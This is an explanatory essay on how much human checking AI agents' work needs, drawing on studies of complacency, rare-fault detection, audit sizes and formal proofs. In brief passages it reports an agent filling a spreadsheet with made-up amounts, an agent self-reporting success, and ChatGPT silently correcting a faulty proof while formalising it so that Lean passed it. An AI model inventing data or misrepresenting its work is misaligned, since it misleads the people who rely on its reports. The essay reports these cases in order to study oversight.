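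People accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes, which take more effort to check, than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced these errors in the largest mazes, where it saved the most effort, but made no clear difference in the others. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, because people had to trace it themselves. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent. In an exploratory test, the route changed colour wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

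In the model's terms, people check more when κ is low or c is high. The experiments don't test the formula for checking time, and the only consequence of a wrong turn in a maze is a lost bonus.

People may also check less as they come to trust an agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well before. One described becoming "mindless" once they knew the AI was doing a good job. The researchers then watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faults that made a visible check fail, but often missed those that didn't, while feeling highly confident. Some had run only general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

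A field experiment found that better AI can make final decisions worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and told them how good the AI advising them was. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with a weaker one. The difference came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were better at improving on the weaker AI's advice.

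This goes further than Lijo's model, in which escaped faults stay level as the agent improves. But an all-or-nothing check can produce the same pattern even when nobody is careless. With the figures in Lijo's experiment, a full check is worthwhile for an agent with a 5% error rate but not for one with a 4% rate. If a full check catches everything, switching to the better agent raises the share of briefs that end up faulty from zero to 4%, while the expected time lost to checking and faults falls from 27 minutes to 24. Dell'Acqua's model works in a similar way. The recruiters' lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that they made a bad trade-off, although an employer who wanted the best candidates could still reasonably object.

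### When faults become rare

The formula also assumes that κ stays the same however rare faults are, but research on visual search suggests that people get worse at finding things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

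When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. In 1,000 trials, people would miss about 35 of 500 common targets (7%) and 3 of 10 rare ones (30%). The model's ideal checker also misses a larger share of rarer faults, because it spends less time looking. A rising miss rate becomes a problem when people think they are still checking as well as before.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change measurably. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right, since most of that feedback confirmed there had been nothing to find. Smaller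 studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

Attention could also play a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed a larger share of the targets when they appeared in 10% of trials than when they appeared in 50%, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of that difference. This result depends on people honestly reporting their own attention.

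If rare faults are harder to find, improving the agent could make checking less effective. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but κ doubles from 5 minutes to 10 because the checker's attention drifts. The break-even rate rises to 1.7%, so checking is no longer worth the time, and 1% of drafts go out with a fault instead of 0.85%. The doubling is hypothetical, and the effect may be very different for someone reading a contract or a program, since these experiments mostly used quick searches of images.

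A second reviewer may help less than expected. Two people who each miss 30% of faults would together miss 9% if their mistakes were independent. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see equally few faults can develop the same bias and miss the same ones. If both missed exactly the same faults, the pair would still miss 30%.

Caruso and colleagues describe a more promising approach. Giving people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made them more willing to report targets in the long stretches that followed. A team could try this by mixing drafts with known faults into normal work. Offering larger rewards for finding rare targets also helps, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger influence than reward. The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to eliminate, according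 to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

### How many clean audits before checking can stop

Checking every draft stops being worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below q†, but a team has to measure that rate. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k independent drafts are all error-free is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q†, the team needs a run of error-free drafts long enough that its chance of occurring would be only 5% if the rate were q†. That takes about 3/q† drafts. In Lijo's example, the team would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them.

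At 30 minutes each, 352 thorough audits take 176 hours. A team that had been spending 12.3 minutes checking each draft would have to skip about 860 checks to recover that time, or fewer if the audits replaced checks it would have done anyway. If an escaped fault would lose the team 6,000 minutes instead of 600, it would need nearly 3,600 audits instead of 352.

The audits have to catch more faults than ordinary checks do, because a draft with a missed fault counts as clean. If they catch only 90% of faults, the team needs about 390 clean results instead of 352. A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck, since even one with half the break-even error rate has only about a 22% chance of producing 352 sound drafts in a row. A single fault doesn't show that the agent is too unreliable, but the team then needs a larger sample to show that it's reliable enough.

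Lijo's experiment includes a case where checking could have stopped. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs without planted errors, and all of them were correct. If the briefs are treated as independent, the model's error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the prices given in the prompt, a full check is worth its cost only if the error rate is above 4.5%, so about 67 audits with no errors would have been enough to justify stopping. However, the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they weren't fully independent. The result applies only to this kind of brief, and a team that changed the model or the instructions would have reason to audit again.

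### When to do the task oneself

Even the best amount of checking may not make an agent worth using. If specifying the task takes P minutes and waiting takes L, the expected cost of using the agent when q is above q† is

P + L + κ ln(q/q†) + qR + κ.

The last κ is the extra time lost to faults that still go uncaught, since q†(c − R) = κ. Doing the task by hand takes H minutes, plus any time later lost to the person's own mistakes.

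In an invented example, a task takes 30 minutes by hand, while using an agent takes 7 minutes of specifying and waiting, plus checking and any losses from faults. κ, R and c are the same as before. If 10% of the agent's drafts are faulty, the expected total with the agent is 25.3 minutes, so using it saves time. If 30% are faulty, the total is 32.8 minutes, so doing the task by hand is faster. The two options take the same time at an error rate of about 20%. But if the person's own work has a 1% chance of containing a fault that wastes 600 minutes, the expected total by hand rises to 36 minutes, and the agent is worth using up to an error rate of about 43%.

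*The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a blog post by a programmer, gives a simpler rule for someone who keeps prompting until the output is good enough. It takes GDPval's formula for repeated tries and adds to each attempt the time to write the prompt and the price of the model, converted into minutes.

In the post's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt takes 5 minutes to prompt, 1 to run and 5 to check. The agent breaks even if about one attempt in four succeeds. If checking takes 15 minutes instead of 5, nearly half of the attempts have to succeed.

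The post argues that people usually underestimate checking time because they remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute failures before it. It therefore helps to decide in advance how long to keep trying. In this example, four failed attempts take 44 minutes, about as long as doing the task by hand.

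## Task features that make checking cheap or expensive

The nine cases differ in what people checked and in what researchers timed. The table gives the main figures from each. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Case | Unaided time | Generation time | Checking or repair time | What researchers measured | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office deliverables (GDPval) | 404 min | 4.5 min | 109 min | Graders' time ranking two or more deliverables | – |
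| Developers in their own code (METR) | About 2 h, averaged over work with and without AI | About 4% of task time, spent waiting | About 9% of task time, including cleaning up | Labelled screen recordings | – |
| Company code review | – | – | 20% longer from first review to merge for AI-authored changes | Elapsed time | Only reverts and bug reports |
| Bun's port to Rust | 5,400 h (guess) | 11 days, including tests | 1,340 h to read 535,496 lines once (never done) | Project dates; the reading speed is assumed | 19 regressions known by July |
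| Patches that passed tests | 78 min | – | 26 min of repair | Reviewers' estimates for four patches | Maintainers rejected 61% of passing patches in a separate study |
| Drafted replies to patients (Netherlands) | 157 s | – | 153 s, including writing | Software logs | – |
| Reports with citations | – | – | 9 s to 3 min per claim | Annotators' time in two studies | – |
| Data analysis (BCG consultants) | 37.7 min | – | Not separated; 30.9 min for the whole task with GPT-4 | Whole-task time | 29% of final answers wrong, against 16% without AI |
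| Web agents (second Magentic-UI study) | 7.1–7.7 min (guesses) | – | 6.5–8.7 min | Timed checks | 35% to 61% of verdicts on wrong answers |

Only the web-agent study reports how long the task takes unaided, a measured checking time and a count of missed errors, and its unaided times are participants' guesses. The checking times measure different things, so they shouldn't be ranked. Examining what made each check quick or slow is safer.

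### Whether checking is generally easier than doing

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are far easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but checking a finished grid is quick. But he notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

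Wei is mainly interested in which tasks AI can learn. He argues that training is easier when people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

A task can meet most of these conditions and still leave a person with a lot of checking. The tests in METR's study of patches were fast and could run on thousands of patches, but maintainers rejected 61% of the patches that passed. In Wei's terms, the tests didn't track quality closely enough. The same problem affects his own example that any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works. A layperson can quickly check that photos load, but not that the site is secure.

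John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that verification is not easier than generation in general. His example is the halting problem. Writing a program that stops is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it stops.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the writer can pick an easy program while the checker has to deal with every possible one. Someone who delegates work to an agent can avoid this problem by sending back a program that is too convoluted to judge and asking for one that obviously stops. This works well when a clearer version exists and asking for it takes little effort. It doesn't help when the program looks fine but isn't, as with the agent that filled a spreadsheet with plausible made-up amounts.

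*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* contrasts Wentworth's view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who in Wentworth's reading thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth's counterexamples are the goods in his own house, which have flaws that buyers don't notice. But a hidden flaw in a refrigerator doesn't show that building a better refrigerator would be easier than spotting the flaw. The disagreement is partly about two different quantities, the checking ratio and the number of errors that checking misses. Checking can be much easier than doing the work, with a very low checking ratio, and still miss too many errors.

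### What the analogy with NP leaves out

People often cite *NP*, a class of yes-or-no problems in computer science, as support for the idea that checking is easy. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

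*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

NP is defined as the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly, so it isn't evidence that most problems have this property. Factoring also has a complete specification, since two numbers either multiply to the given product or don't. In contrast, a request for a report on electric buses leaves the user and the agent to decide what makes a report good.

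Checking time depends just as much on the certificate, meaning the evidence supplied with a claim. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and hands over only the product, claiming that it has exactly two prime factors. The claim is true and was easy to produce, but nobody can practically confirm it by factoring the number. If the person also hands over the primes, the check takes a split second. An agent's output often resembles the bare product, because the agent reports a conclusion without the evidence that would make it quick to check.

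NP also guarantees a certificate only when the answer is yes. Anyone who has a route through 50 towns that is shorter than 2,000 km can prove that one exists by adding up the distances. But no known kind of short evidence would always settle a claim that no such route exists. Requests for the cheapest hotel or all of the tuna recipes are similar, because the checker has to confirm that there is no cheaper hotel or missing recipe, though a website that sorts by price can make the hotel search manageable.

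Even where the analogy fits, it is about how computing time grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't show whether a person will need 6 minutes or 60 to check a one-page brief.

### Eight features of the work

The table pairs an easier check with a harder one for each feature. Most of the examples come from the nine cases.

| Feature | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification that a machine can check | A port that must behave like the old program | A new feature with no tests |
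| Evidence attached to the output | A claim linked to a single statement from its source (9 seconds) | A claim linked to a passage (31 seconds) |
| Fault visible in one place | An extra dish in a shopping cart | A made-up ticket price inside a total |
| Claim of completeness | Five recipes that each contain tuna | All the tuna recipes on the site |
| Hidden choices | A stated assumption about where a family lives | An unstated rule that drops undelivered orders |
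| Shifting or personal criteria | A patch that must fix a reported crash | A patch that must suit the project's style |
| Checker's familiarity | A note on a visit the doctor attended | A note on a visit the doctor missed |
| Length of the output | One booking page | A million lines of code |

Guan's citation test comes closest to isolating one of these features, because annotators did the same job with more or less precise links, although different systems had written the summaries. Most of the other pairs are supported only by single examples or by reasoning, and tasks usually differ in several of these features at once.

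A machine-checkable specification can save the most human time, as in the Bun example, but someone has to write it. For a complicated program, writing a complete formal description can take as much work as writing the code. Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can make a task easier to check. Preparation doesn't always make checking trivial, though. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but someone still has to look up a name that isn't on the list.

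Deciding what to specify also takes human judgement. In a blog post on verification, Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. A machine can check whether the code passes one person's tests, but not whether those tests left out something the other person would have cared about.

Checking can be easier when an agent attaches evidence to its claims, because the reviewer can compare each claim with its evidence instead of searching for it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says it is much easier to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it. This applies only to the bugs the model reports, so a developer who confirms all ten bugs on a list still doesn't know whether there is an eleventh. The evidence also has to come from something other than the agent's opinion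 of its own work, which was the source of the green ticks in the third Magentic-UI study.

Some faults are visible only when a reader compares two parts of the output. A report with 20 sections has only 20 sections to check individually, but 190 pairs of sections that could contradict each other (20 × 19 / 2). Reading time grows more slowly than the number of pairs because a person reading from start to finish doesn't compare each pair separately. But a contradiction between sections 3 and 17 is easier to miss than a misspelled name.

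Claims that a result is complete usually take a long time to check because the checker has to search again, unless an independent total, such as a shop's own count of its orders, shows whether anything is missing.

When an agent's work depends on choices it doesn't state, most of the work of checking is noticing that it made them. An analysis with five choices and two reasonable options for each could have up to 32 (2⁵) different results. The agent can list the choices in five lines, which a person who knows the subject can read in a minute, but the list will omit any choice the agent didn't record.

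Personal criteria can make work very easy or very hard to check, depending on who checks it. Someone who asked for a friendly email can tell at a glance whether they like it, but an assistant checking the email for them has to guess. Criteria can also change during the work. Liang notes that in exploratory work people often discover what they want by seeing results. They then have to stay involved however good the agent is, because they had no fixed request to check the first result against.

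Familiarity shortens both the check and the work, so it may barely change the ratio of checking time to production time. Its larger benefit may be that checkers miss fewer errors, but no study in the nine cases both timed familiar and unfamiliar checkers on the same output and counted the errors each group missed.

Length has a similar effect on checking time and production time. If a report twice as long takes twice as long to write and twice as long to check, the ratio stays the same, but the report is more likely to contain a fault. If each of 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

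Liang also uses a simple formula to show how automated checks interact with length. The human effort per decision is

ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02,

where ν is the share of decisions the agent can't infer from what it already knows, and v runs from 0 (a machine can check nothing) to 1 (it can check everything). With ν at 0.3, effort per decision falls from 0.37 to 0.08 as v rises from 0 to 1. A task twice as long still takes twice the effort, because the person has twice as many decisions to explain. The constants are assumptions, so the formula shows the shape of the argument and not a real saving.

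### One theorem, two ways to check it

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison than the nine cases because people can check the same theorem by different methods. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%.

Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for four years, and in 2003 their chairman reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations.

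Hales then started the Flyspeck project to write the entire proof in a form that a proof checker could verify. He and his collaborators finished in 2014. Most of the computing went into one set of inequalities, which took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Anyone who trusts the proof checker can now accept the theorem without reading the 250 pages.

They still have to read what the computer proved. For balls of radius 1, the formal statement says that every packing has some constant c such that, for every distance r of at least 1, the number of ball centres within r of the origin is at most

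πr³/√18 + cr².

Comparing volumes shows that this matches Kepler's claim. Each ball has volume 4π/3, and the region within distance r has volume 4πr³/3, so N balls fill about N/r³ of it. By the formula, that fraction is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r shrinks towards zero, leaving π/√18, or about 74%.

The reader also has to look up the definition of a packing, which should require the centres to be at least 2 apart. If someone had typed 3 by mistake, the statement would still be true and the proof checker would still accept a valid proof of it, but the theorem would no longer cover balls that touch. Only a person who knows what the conjecture is about would notice the mistake.

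The next table uses invented reading speeds to show how checking time changes with length under the two methods. A referee needs two hours per page, and reading the formal statement with its definitions takes five hours in total.

| Length of the written proof | Referee reads the proof | Person reads the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pages | 100 h | 5 h |
| 250 pages | 500 h | 5 h |
| 1,147 pages | 2,294 h | 5 h |

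The last row uses the length of a real proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct.

Human time stays flat in the right-hand column because a short statement specifies everything the proof must show. This is an exception to Liang's assumption that a longer task needs more explanation. Human time would rise above five hours if the theorem depended on many new definitions, because the reader would have to check each one.

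Formalising the proof also takes work. Flyspeck took about 11 years, far longer than the referees did. AI has made this step much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Finding it took 88 hours and up to 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that it took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and verify it. Both figures are machine time, so neither measures how long a person needs to check the formal statement.

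The ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, fill 249 pages. Each result comes with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, so someone who trusts the proof checker has to read only the formal statements.

### When the formal proof is a different proof

A formal proof establishes its own statement, but the written argument beside it can still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this by giving ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1.

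When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT replaced the incorrect factors with the correct ones, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the Lean version passed might conclude that the written proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

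A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to check only the formal statement. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate in new work has to check the written argument for that step, because the Lean proof doesn't cover it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. As with Wentworth's example, this claim is about a method that would have to work on every text. A mathematician can still compare one short theorem with its Lean version.

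### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test of the model on about 4,000 problems. On average, a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

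The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. The quick withdrawals show that someone was still checking, but not how many errors remain.

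Nobody has reported how long mathematicians have spent on these papers. If each family has one main result, about 216 results lack a Lean proof. Reading them would take 8,640 hours if an expert needed a 40-hour week for each, while the model used about 650 hours of computing on them. The 40-hour figure is a guess, and it would be far too low for some of these papers. According to Infobae, the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

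Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, who has long promoted Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even if Lean verified all 30, mathematicians would still have to judge which ones were worth their time.

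### Can people check any faster?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will limit how much the economy gains from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, while the cost of verifying the result is "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening, and companies have a growing incentive to use unchecked work. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) summarises the argument, describing checking time as "fixed by biology".

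As support, they note that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. That fits the theory, although confirming the facts in a chat reply often takes longer than the few seconds needed to judge an image.

People can check work faster if they have less to read and can find the evidence sooner, even if biology limits how fast they read. Precise citations cut checking time in Guan's study from 31 seconds per claim to 9, and AgentGUI cut the time to find a fact in a trace from 145 seconds to 90. With a formal proof, a person can read one statement instead of hundreds of pages. Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend investing in observability (tools that show what agents did) and in reliable reference data to check results against. Their claim is better read as a warning about what happens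 without that investment than as a prediction that checking can't get faster.

Faster checks can also miss just as many errors, as in the third Magentic-UI study. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because both models may miss the same errors. A proof checker avoids this problem when verifying the steps of a proof, because it applies fixed rules, but it does not check whether the statement being proved is the right one.

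Their argument is stronger for the total amount of checking than for the time each check takes. If better citations cut the time per claim from 31 seconds to 9, but agents produce ten times as many claims, checking them all will take 2.9 times as long. Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to automate the junior jobs in which people learn to recognise bad work, which would leave fewer experts to check it later. MIT Sloan adds that AI could train new experts much faster by letting them practise on simulated work.
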